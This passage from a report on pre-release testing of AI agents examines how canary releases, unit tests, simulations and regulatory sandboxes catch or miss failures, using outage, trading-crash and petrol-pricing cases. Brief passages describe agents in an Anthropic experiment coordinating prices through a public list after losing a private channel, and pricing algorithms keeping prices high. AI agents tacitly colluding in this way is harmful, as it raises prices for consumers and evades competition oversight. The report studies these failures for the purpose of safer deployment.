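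Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley give no count of incidents to support this, so it is best read as an informed guess. The remaining incidents, which canaries would not prevent, may include some that had nothing to do with a new release. The article is undated but cites a talk from 2018. The figures from Azure and Waze are historical baselines for ordinary software, and a developer should not expect to catch the same share of faults in AI agents.

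### How many machines a severe failure needs

A canary release may catch faults that simpler tests could have found earlier. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 severe user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost normal access or their data.

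These systems typically run on large clusters of machines, but 98% of the failures could occur on three machines or fewer, and 84% on one or two. Unit tests, which are small automatic tests of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the failures. About three quarters of the failures happened every time the triggering events took place in the right order.

Finding the events that trigger a failure is harder than reproducing them afterwards. Most of the failures needed more than one event, although 90% needed no more than three. In one failure, a user stored a file and then added to it, and an operator later started another machine. These routine steps together left the system unable to make a backup copy of the data. Yuan and colleagues sort the triggering events into nine types, which gives 729 sequences of three even before a tester chooses which file or machine each event affects.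 A tester could reproduce 77% of the failures with hindsight, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults ordinary testing would have found.

The results for catastrophic failures are better evidence that testing before release could have helped. In 92% of these failures, the software detected a problem that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. Yuan and colleagues judge that simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the fault in 58% of all the catastrophic failures. In one, a programmer had left a "TODO" note where the recovery code should have been. The omission brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines, but a tester could have found it using fewer.

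In another case, a client computer with faulty memory wrongly reported that every piece of data it read was corrupt. Once it had reported all three copies of a piece of data, the central machine marked that data as lost for every user. A test with one faulty client and a few storage machines could have produced this failure. Testers of AI agents can similarly add a malfunctioning agent to a simulation and check whether the others act on its false reports.

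All but one of the 198 failures could be reproduced on fewer than ten machines. The exception took more than 1,024. Too many clients connected to a database at once, which exceeded an operating system limit and hung the entire cluster. The true share of density-dependent failures could be higher than one in 200, because Yuan and colleagues took their sample from databases of software bugs, which are less likely to include overloads caused by ordinary demand rather than faulty code. AI agents also behave less predictably than these systems did, so a single run of a unit test would be weaker evidence for them.

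### When a check or a stage covers the wrong thing

Two large outages show that faults in single copies can still get past testing and staged rollout. The first came from CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as regular. More than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

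The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, not a new program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule required the software to check a 21st piece of information about activity on the computer. The software supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of the list and crashed. This also crashed Windows, because the software runs in the core of the operating system.

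CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read that field. The first rules that the company released to customers also accepted any value there. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked every new rule before release. It compared the rules with a definition that wrongly listed 21 inputs, so it approved a rule that the software could not process.

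TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* quotes the company's reasons for going ahead, which were the earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the previous successful releases. None of these was evidence about a rule that used the 21st field, because no such rule had been tried.

Almost any test with the real file and software would have caught this fault. One computer would have been enough, because it would have crashed the next time Windows sent the software a notification of the relevant kind. A canary release to 0.1% of the affected systems would have hit about 8,000 and probably revealed the fault quickly. CrowdStrike had no staged release for these rules. It treated them as configuration data and designed them to reach customers fast, since a delay leaves computers open to new attacks. But the fault was so obvious that even a short first stage would have prevented most of the harm.

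Withdrawing a bad update doesn't repair a computer that can no longer start normally. About 99% of CrowdStrike's usual number of Windows sensors were online by 29 July, ten days after the release. The company has since added canary tests for new rules and now releases them in progressively wider stages, with time between stages to collect measurements.

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 is a harder case because Google had released the faulty code in stages, region by region, without trouble. The code was part of Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are within customers' quotas. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty part of the code never ran during the rollout because it needed a certain kind of policy change to activate it.

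That change came at about 10:45 am Pacific time. It contained blank fields by mistake, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, a notice from one of Google's customers, reports that the incident began at 10:49 and lasted three hours.

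A longer rollout would have helped only if somebody had made such a policy change during it. The rule of three applies to trials that could have failed, and there were none for this part of the code. A unit test with a blank field could have exposed the fault, but somebody would have had to think of writing one. The code lacked proper error handling, the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found behind most catastrophic failures.

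Google's report says the code also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets an operator turn on part of a program for one region or project at a time, starting with the company's own. According to a copy of the report published by Ventrata, another customer, a flag would have let Google catch the fault in staging, a test environment used before release. Releasing the policy change gradually could also have limited the damage. Google's chapter on canary releases already lists configuration and data among the things to release gradually, but the company manages quotas globally, so its systems spread the change everywhere at once.

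Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had outages in November and December 2025 after configuration changes that also bypassed gradual release. A canary release to a small part of its network could have limited the damage both times.

Agents also depend on this kind of data. A developer might release a new model over several weeks, then change the standing instructions, the available tools or a shared price list for every agent in one afternoon. The gradual release of the model would provide no evidence about how the agents handle that change, so the developer would have to test the change separately and release it in stages too.

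### Overloads that outlast their cause

Stopping a fault does not always end the outage. According to TrustLayer's notice, Google bypassed the faulty quota check, and most regions then recovered within two hours of the outage starting. In the us-central1 region, the database of quota policies became overloaded, and recovery took about an hour longer.

An overload can sustain itself if it creates more work for the overloaded system. Engineers call this a metastable failure. A brief disturbance pushes the system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the disturbance ends. The delay in us-central1 shows that an overload can prolong an outage after engineers have dealt with the original fault, though it doesn't prove that this overload sustained itself.

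Suppose a booking service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800 from agents. The old agents send each request once and give up if they get no answer within a second. The new agents try up to three times. On a normal day every answer arrives in time, so no agent retries and the two versions produce identical measurements.

Then a short network fault leaves 8,000 requests waiting. The service needs eight seconds to work through them, so by the time it reaches a newly arrived request, the agent that sent it has stopped waiting and the work is wasted. Each new agent now sends three times as many requests as normal. If a share p of the agents are new, the service receives 800 × (1 + 2p) requests a second while the queue lasts.

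| Share of new agents | Requests per second during the backlog | Change in the backlog per second | Time to clear 8,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | −200 | 40 seconds |
| 5% | 880 | −120 | 67 seconds |
| 10% | 960 | −40 | 200 seconds |
| 12.5% | 1,000 | 0 | Never |
| 25% | 1,200 | +200 | Never |
| 100% | 2,400 | +1,400 | Never |

The times are approximate because agents stop retrying once the queue is short enough for answers to arrive within a second, but the threshold is still clear. The service recovers by itself below 12.5%, while above that the queue keeps growing after the network fault ends, until the operator rejects requests, empties the queue or stops the retries.

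A 5% canary would almost certainly pass. Most canaries would not include a network fault, and without one both versions would look the same. If a fault did occur, the service would recover 27 seconds later than usual, which an operator could easily overlook. The control group would have the same delay because both groups use the same service.

Testing at a quiet time hides the problem even when every agent runs the new version. Suppose the service receives 300 requests a second at night. If every agent sends each request three times, the total rises to 900, still below the limit of 1,000, so the backlog shrinks by 100 a second and clears in 80 seconds. A developer who deliberately caused a network fault at night would see the service recover and might conclude that the new version was safe, although the same fault at midday would cause an outage that did not end by itself.

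Recovery slows before the rollout reaches the threshold, which gives a warning. In the example, the backlog shrinks by 200 requests a second with no new agents and by 120 when 5% of agents are new. If recovery keeps slowing at that rate, the backlog would stop shrinking at 12.5%. A developer could cause a short pause at each stage of a rollout, always at a busy time, and measure how quickly the backlog clears. Deliberately disrupting a service that people are using would be hard to justify for a hospital or a payment system.

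Running the test on a separate copy of the service is safer, with every agent updated and traffic at its daily peak. The tester interrupts the copy for ten seconds and checks whether it recovers. Google warns that artificial traffic may not match how real demand shifts, and that fake requests to a billing system could charge real customers. The copy therefore needs a stand-in for anything that moves money. It also needs the real service's limits on waiting time and capacity, because a simulated service that can answer any number of requests would never overload.

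The number of retries is harder to predict with AI agents because they may invent their own ways of retrying, as some did in Anthropic's experiment with a shared job queue. A tester who assumed three attempts per agent would have badly underestimated the load there, so the test should use the actual agents and count their requests.

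## Trading failures, market rules and partial adoption of pricing algorithms

Brokers and exchanges relied on automated programs long before AI agents existed. When one of these programs fails badly, regulators often publish details of what its operator had tested beforehand. Three trading failures and a study of pricing software at German petrol stations let readers compare test conditions with the conditions in which a failure appeared. None involved agents built on language models.

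### Knight Capital and the server that missed an update

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer order and sent one or more smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. In summer 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August.

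The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had previously switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. If switched on again, Power Peg would keep sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough.

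From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At about 8:01 am on 1 August, an internal system started sending e-mails to staff that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

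Once trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth still used the flag's old meaning. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The staged installation probably gave no warning because the programme had not started, so no orders should have carried the flag with its new meaning. Google's quota-checking code had a similar problem in 2025, when the faulty part never ran during a gradual release.

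Knight's fault also differs from those in the earlier sections because it needed both an old server and a new kind of order. A staged rollout creates such mixtures. If old and new agents meet at random and a share p of them are new, the fraction of meetings with one of each is 2p(1 − p). This is 9.5% when 5% of agents are new, 50% when half are, and zero at full release. A simulation that gives every agent the new version would therefore miss the fault, so the tester also has to simulate mixed populations, including one in which nearly all agents have been updated. Where many people own the agents, some may never update, so the mixture could last for years.

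Knight made the problem worse when it tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to misread it too. Knight could have contained the failure by disconnecting SMARS from the market, but the SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to do this. A developer can check whether rolling back would cause similar errors by replaying current inputs to the old version before relying on it as a fallback.

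The fault began inside one firm but affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. The SEC noted that Knight had no adequate check on the router's output, such as comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A limit based on that comparison could have stopped the excess orders even if no one knew about Power Peg.

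Knight also had an earlier warning about its controls. In October 2011, it used artificial data in a weekend disaster-recovery test, and on Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices. The mistake cost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider more broadly what would stop other systems from sending wrong orders.

### Nasdaq's Facebook listing and a test at the wrong scale

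When a company's shares first go on sale, the Nasdaq exchange matches the waiting buy and sell orders in an opening auction called a cross. Its system calculates a price and then checks whether anyone cancelled an order during the calculation. If so, it calculates again. According to *SEC Fines NASDAQ for Violations Surrounding Facebook IPO*, a case summary by the law firm Seward & Kissel, the check had been in place since December 2010 and a recalculation normally took one or two milliseconds.

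Before Facebook's listing on 18 May 2012, Nasdaq tested its system with up to 40,000 orders. On the day, it received more than 496,000, according to SEC findings quoted by Courthouse News. The system went into a loop because new cancellations kept arriving during each recalculation. Each recalculation included only the first of these cancellations, so the next check also failed, according to the SEC order on Nasdaq.

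An example with invented figures shows why a modest change of scale can have such a large effect. Let c be the average number of cancellations that arrive during one calculation. Each calculation deals with one cancellation, so the system catches up if c is below 1 and falls further behind if c is above 1. Suppose c is 0.02 in a test with 40,000 orders, so 98% of calculations pass the check at the first attempt. With 12.4 times as many orders, cancellations arrive 12.4 times as fast. If each calculation also takes 12.4 times as long, c rises 154-fold to about 3, so about three cancellations arrive for every one the system deals with.

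In this example, doubling the size of the test would have given a warning. The share of calculations interrupted by a cancellation would rise from 2% at 40,000 orders to 8% at 80,000 and 27% at 160,000. At 320,000, c would exceed 1 and the test would enter the loop. The test would need realistic cancellations as well as enough orders, because even half a million orders could not cause a loop if nobody cancelled any.

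The real system fell 19 minutes behind. According to the SEC, the system set the opening price from orders and cancellations received up to 11:11 am, which left out more than 38,000 orders. Seward & Kissel report that about 30,000 orders then remained stuck for more than two hours. Shares of Zynga, a games company, also could not resume trading after a halt because the Facebook auction was occupying the system they needed.

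Nasdaq could not have used a canary release for Facebook's opening auction, because a company lists its shares only once and the auction has to combine all the orders to set a single price. Earlier, smaller listings were the closest thing to a staged rollout, but Nasdaq could not learn from them how the system would behave at Facebook's scale. Simulation was the obvious way to find out, and the volume was at least partly foreseeable because people widely expected the listing to be among the largest ever.

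### 24 August 2015 and safeguards that affected each other

After the Flash Crash of 2010, US exchanges introduced rules to stop sudden price swings in individual shares. The rules allow a share to trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share halts trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

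Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how the exchanges introduced the rules in two phases. The first began on 8 April 2013 and covered large companies and some heavily traded funds, but not the first 15 minutes of the day or the period before the close. The second began on 5 August 2013 and covered all shares, throughout the day, by 12 May 2014. During the second phase, large shares had halts on only 18% of days, while smaller ones had them every day. Halts were also disproportionately common in the first 15 minutes of trading. Starting with large shares and excluding the opening minutes was cautious, but it delayed the most useful evidence about how the rules worked.

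On Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent US share prices down sharply at the opening. The New York Stock Exchange counted 1,278 trading halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to The Star's *NYSE calls for coordination among exchanges to ease volatility* (2016). SEC staff examined the morning in a research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports their findings. Of the halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange, and 220 were in other securities. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, but 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

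Trading in one fund, which holds shares chosen for their low volatility, halted five times before 9:55. It resumed for 15 to 32 seconds between halts. Since the price has to stay at the edge of its band for 15 seconds before a halt, it must have reached the edge almost as soon as trading resumed.

The auction rules help explain the repeated halts. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds, allowed a reopening price to differ only slightly from the last price. The limit was 1% for securities priced above $50. The exchange later judged its limits too narrow in a notice published by the Federal Register (2015). If a fund last traded at $60 and buyers will now pay only $54, the auction cannot set a price below $59.40, so the fund reopens well above $54. Selling then pushes the price to the bottom of the new price band, and trading halts again.

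Two other safeguards affected each other. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the opening pages of the SEC note, describes a rule that pauses the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The largest fund tracking that index was down 7.8% by 9:35, but the index never fell by more than 5.2%. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. This slow, careful opening therefore probably helped prevent the market-wide pause. Nobody can be sure that a pause would have helped, but testing either safeguard alone would not have revealed the connection.

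Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the trading halts in funds to a surge in trading and fewer people willing to take the other side. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to be halted. Ordinary days with a few dozen halts were therefore a poor guide to a day when hundreds of funds came under the same pressure.

Ordinary trading did reveal some faults. For example, when a share opened without a trade, the rules could place its first price band around an inaccurate price and cause needless halts. The exchanges corrected this, and halts fell sharply, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). This fault could appear in one share on a quiet morning, whereas the repeated halts of 24 August also needed a rare trigger, which came 15 months after the rules had reached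 every share.

The rules were officially still a pilot on 24 August, but only in the sense that they were provisional. They already covered the whole market, so the pilot no longer limited how many people were exposed.

A simulation with one fund, a large fall in demand and NYSE Arca's auction rule could have reproduced the loop of halts. Finding the connection with the market-wide pause would have been harder, because the simulation would also have had to include the late openings and the source of the index's prices. The ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the halts worked but that exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. It had an interest in blaming the exchanges instead of the funds, though the changes that followed support its point about reopening.

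The SEC approved new reopening rules in January 2017 (Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, 2017). They required other exchanges to wait for the auction at the exchange that lists the share, and related changes let the auction's price range widen gradually. The rules took effect in November 2017, 27 months after the failure. When the SEC made the whole scheme permanent in April 2019, the exchanges reported that it had worked well during volatile trading in February 2018. They also reported that nothing like 24 August had happened again, so the new rules remained untested under such conditions.

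The 2019 order also shows the limits of replay. The exchanges wanted narrower bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, and past data suggested that band hits and trading halts could quadruple for shares. The exchanges expected a smaller rise because traders would adjust their offers to the new bands. The SEC approved the change and said that analysing this adjustment in advance would not have been practical. A simulation could have compared several possible reactions, but only live trading could show how traders would react.

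### German petrol stations where every rival had to adopt

The three trading failures happened within hours, but pricing software can also do harm without any visible breakdown. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for such harm in Germany, where software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they had no public list of which stations used the software.

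The researchers inferred adoption from changes in each station's behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, explain the method in a separate summary. The researchers tracked four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to changes in oil prices, and how strongly it responded to changes in the local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to identify the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software.

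Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy the software when its margins (price minus cost) were about to change anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to indicate whether the brand's head office was supporting adoption. A station is more likely to adopt if head office helps to pay, whatever is happening locally. On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

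Stations without local rivals saw no such increase, so the software probably did more than improve demand predictions. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none had. Clark and Ershov say this is in line with estimates of the effect of coordinated pricing among petrol stations.

A chain that tried the software at one station in a two-station town would therefore have seen no rise in margins. A random trial across the country would have shown only a small rise. The table is based on an assumed 40% rise in margins when both stations in a market have the software and no change when only one does.

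| Share of stations with the software | Two-station markets with at least one adopter | Share of those markets where both adopt | Average rise in margins across those markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.75% | 2.6% | 1% |
| 20% | 36% | 11% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 13% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

With 5% adoption, the average price rise of 1% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in fuel prices. A cluster trial, with the software at every station in a few towns, would be more likely to detect the effect, but drivers in those towns would pay higher prices for fuel.

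Who judges the trial also matters. A petrol company would probably treat higher margins as a success and roll the software out faster. The harm falls on customers, so a regulator would have to define that harm as a failure and obtain prices from every competitor to detect it.

### How firm the petrol-station result is

The two increases were 9% and 28% in an earlier working-paper version of the study, compared with roughly 15% and almost 40% in the later one. The effect was absent with one adopter and large with two in both versions, so that pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

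The researchers' method of identifying adopters adds more uncertainty. Random mistakes would probably make the effect look smaller. If each station labelled as an adopter had a 10% chance of not using the software, only 81% of the markets labelled as having two adopters would really have two. A measured rise of 40% would then mean a true rise of about 49%, provided that the other 19% had no rise.

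Non-random mistakes would be more serious. Two of the four signs of adoption, frequent price changes and fast reactions to rivals, could also appear if managers changed how they competed. The researchers might then count a change in human strategy as an effect of software. Using brand-wide adoption reduces this risk but does not remove it, since a head office could introduce software and a new pricing policy together.

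Even if software caused the increase, the records do not show how. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Separate programs might have learned that price cuts are unprofitable, or a shared supplier's pricing rule might have reduced competition between its customers. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators conduct a census of pricing software to help distinguish between these explanations. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

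### Simulated and observed pricing compared

The German evidence supports the main finding of the simulations, that automated sellers can end up with high prices without anyone telling them to collude. It also partly supports the mechanism. In earlier simulations, such as those of Calvano and colleagues, simple learning programs kept prices high by punishing a rival's price cut for a limited time. In German markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to respond to a price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little to gain from a price cut if it expects rivals to match it at once.

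Public prices may help sellers coordinate, both in Anthropic's experiment and in petrol markets. The agents in the experiment used a public list to match each other's prices after losing their private channel, and Clark and Ershov note that disclosure rules let petrol-pricing software monitor rivals perfectly. A simulation could test whether delaying the list by a day lowers prices, which would be hard for a regulator to try across a whole country.

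Simulation and theory are less reliable guides to what happens when only some sellers adopt. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) presents a model in which all firms can charge higher prices once one of them has better pricing technology, because slower rivals know that it will respond quickly. The German duopolies did not show this effect. The difference may come from the markets, the software or errors in identifying adopters. A developer would expect a trial with one adopter to reveal the problem if relying on the model, but not if relying on the German result.

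The German data also cannot show how well simulations of language-model agents predict real prices. The stations adopted an earlier kind of software, and nobody has built a simulation matched to those markets and compared its margins with the real ones. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested were sensitive to small changes in their instructions, a source of variation that the petrol software may not have.

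Clark and Ershov propose that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. The test would be simple to run, because it needs only one algorithm and a scripted rival that lowers its price. However, a seller in a fiercely competitive market may also match price cuts, so the response alone doesn't show that an algorithm is harmful. The tester would also have to put the algorithm in a market where every seller uses a pricing algorithm, measure the margins, and repeat the test with algorithms from different suppliers.

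## Regulatory sandboxes and what they can observe

Clark and Ershov's proposal would have regulators test pricing software before firms use it. Financial regulators already supervise tests of new products, although mainly to help those products reach customers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016. According to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *FCA Regulatory sandbox*, firms had to apply in half-yearly groups until 2021, when the FCA began taking applications year-round.

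### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* (2022) sets five conditions for entry. A firm's product must be meant for the UK financial market, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The firm must also need the regulator's help and be ready to test. A firm has a stronger case if it has already done some testing, has a plan with clear success criteria, and can compensate customers if something goes wrong.

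The FCA aims to finish a first check of an application within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials then considers it, which usually takes another 8 to 12 weeks, and an accepted firm spends about four weeks preparing with a case officer. That makes 14 to 19 weeks before testing starts, and longer if the firm needs a licence. The licence for a sandbox test is restricted and may limit the number or type of customers the firm can serve. The FCA can waive a particular rule or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action, but the sandbox doesn't suspend the rules in general.

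The test normally lasts about six months, and the firm then has three months to submit a final report. If the test went well, the firm can apply to have the restrictions lifted. This is a staged rollout with few stages, because a firm may go directly from a test with a few customers to a licence with no limit on customers.

According to the guide, the sandbox excludes taking deposits, underwriting insurance and operating certain trading venues because these activities are too complex. A company could therefore test an agent that moves its customers' savings between banks, but it could not use the sandbox to test how a new bank would react when the money arrived. The exclusions protect customers, but they also rule out testing some of the activities in which many agents' decisions would interact.

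### What the published results measure

The FCA received 146 applications in its regulatory sandbox's first year and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing, according to FF News' *Financial Conduct Authority Outlines Lessons Learned in year one*. These figures come from the FCA's own review of whether the sandbox had met its objectives. The sandbox's main purpose was to promote competition in the interests of consumers.

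CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* describes one of the tests. A firm promised homeowners that it would sell their property within 90 days or lend them 95% of its market value interest-free. The test measured demand, customer satisfaction and whether the firm could sell in time. Demand exceeded expectations, and the firm used customer feedback to try out better prices.

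The service was not an AI agent, but it shows how a good test result can leave a systemic risk unexamined. Suppose the firm guarantees the sale of 100 homes worth £300,000 each. If five remain unsold after 90 days, it has to lend about £1.4 million. In a housing slump, 50 might remain unsold, and the firm would have to lend about £14 million when borrowing was hardest. If it had grown large by then, its own attempts to sell could push prices down further. A six-month test in an ordinary market would measure the first case but provide little evidence about the second.

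In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues compared the funding of firms before and after they joined the FCA's sandbox with that of firms that had not joined. The firms that joined later raised more capital. The comparison accounts for differences between firms that stay constant over time, but the FCA picks well-prepared firms, and some of those might have attracted investors anyway.

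More funding is a sensible measure of whether a sandbox helps young companies, but it doesn't measure whether the sandbox found systemic failures. If a test revealed that a firm's agents would destabilise a market once they were common, investors would probably stay away, and the sandbox could look less successful because it had found the failure. Using firms' survival as a measure has the same problem.

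No regulator appears to have reported finding a systemic failure of AI agents in a sandbox. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the 41 first-year tests were small and mostly separate, and few of them could have revealed one. Even if all 41 could have, finding none would still be consistent with failures in up to about 7% of products, the 95% upper limit under the rule of three.

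### AI Live Testing

The FCA launched a separate scheme for AI, called AI Live Testing, in 2025. Towers (2026), who heads the regulator's advanced analytics unit, describes it as a structured space in which firms can try AI services in real-world conditions. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical help. According to the FCA, the first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, to test from April until the end of 2026. Their projects range from identity checks to agentic payments, in which an agent starts or completes a payment on someone's behalf. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

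Some respondents anticipated the problem of interacting agents when the FCA consulted on AI Live Testing. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. A small number pointed out that firms often evaluate a model in a single setting and then chain it together with others, so testing should include interactions. Some wanted the FCA to look at a model's effect on markets as well as its performance. A few worried about unlikely events with severe consequences, which they thought were difficult to test for. The FCA did not adopt these views as policy in that document.

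The FCA published its first collection of lessons, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026. It contains 20 short case studies and draws partly on AI Live Testing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Another firm did better by testing AI-written replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them.

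Most of these lessons concern what one firm should do about its own systems, but a few go further. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the FCA expects firms to know whether they depend on a single model, to have a fallback, and to report significant AI failures and near-misses. It also says that agents need continuous checking after release. Near-miss reports could be very useful for detecting systemic failures. A bank whose payment agent briefly stalled would probably treat it as a glitch, but a regulator that received the same report from six banks on the same afternoon would have reason to look for a shared cause.

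### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act has rules for tests inside and outside sandboxes. Article 57 requires each member state to provide at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A developer and the authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report on the results. The developer remains liable for any damage to other people. As in the UK, the plan normally covers one developer's system.

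Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. They need a plan that the authority has approved and, generally, the informed consent of participants. Developers must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

These protections are sensible for a faulty credit score, which a bank can discard before lending, but they are poorly suited to a systemic failure. When energy agents push up a seller's price, some of the households that pay more never used an agent, so nobody had to ask for their consent. Cancelling the agents' decisions would not refund those households. A price-comparison agent also might not count as high-risk under the Act, in which case its developer could release it without using either article.

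### Why small separate tests miss the market

The main objection to relying on sandboxes is that regulators usually admit firms one at a time and keep their tests small. This protects the public, but it also hides failures that depend on how many agents are operating at once.

Savings accounts are an example. In *The Mills Review*, a review of AI and retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, Mills (2026) notes that people in the UK keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. One in five adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Mills suggests that if enough of them used agents, money could move continuously as each agent looked for the best deal, which could in theory change how banks price their accounts.

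If a sandbox test has 1,000 customers with £10,000 each and every agent picks the same bank on the same morning, £10 million moves, which a large bank would hardly notice. If agents controlled a fifth of the £300 billion, the same choice would move £60 billion, 6,000 times as much. The bank that received it might cut its rate the next day, and the banks that lost it would have to replace the funding. The sandbox test would correctly show that its customers earned more interest, but it would be too small to show these effects on the banks.

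Mills reaches a similar conclusion about supervision. He argues that firms relying on the same few models run the same risks, that automated services can pass harm from one firm to another, and that growing problems are hard to notice in complex systems. A regulator that examines one firm at a time would therefore miss these problems. For example, if an update slightly changes the behaviour of a widely used model, each firm may see only a change too small to seem worth acting on. Mills recommends that the FCA monitor correlations between firms, map what they all depend on and stress-test how their systems behave together.

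People who work on these systems seem to share the concern. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute and the FCA held a workshop for more than 30 people from banks, insurers, regulators and other institutions. *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (Goel, 2026) reports that, in an anonymous poll, participants picked failures that become visible only in live, interconnected environments as the most underestimated risk. Other risks came close behind, and the poll measured opinion in one room, not how often such failures occur. Some participants doubted that multi-agent systems would be useful enough to matter much in practice. Participants showed significant interest in testing for systemic risks but ran out of time to discuss it in detail.

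The schemes are also small compared with what firms are doing outside them. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by TechCentral (2026), found that 52% of respondents in finance were already using agents and 23% had gone beyond pilots. AI Live Testing has had 15 places so far. Participating firms volunteer, and they are probably more careful than firms that put tools into use before deciding who was in charge of them.

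### Testing several firms together

A regulator could answer the objection because, unlike any single firm, it can see several firms' systems at once, ask them to take part in one test, and give them all the same artificial data. Parts of this already exist. In August 2023, the FCA opened applications for its permanent Digital Sandbox, an online platform where firms can develop products without real customers. FX News Group's *FCA to launch permanent Digital Sandbox* (2023) mentions an "observation deck" from which regulators and established firms can watch tests in progress at a technical level.

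Testing agents separately, even at the same time, can miss failures that arise only when they interact. Suppose ten firms have agents that trade the same bond, and bad news cuts its price by 5%. Each agent then sells £1 billion of the bond, and will sell another £1 billion if the total fall exceeds 8%. Every £1 billion sold lowers the price by another half a percentage point. When the regulator tests any one agent alone, the price ends up 5.5% lower and the selling stops. When it tests all ten together, the first round of sales takes the fall to 10%, which triggers a second round, and the price ends up 15% lower.

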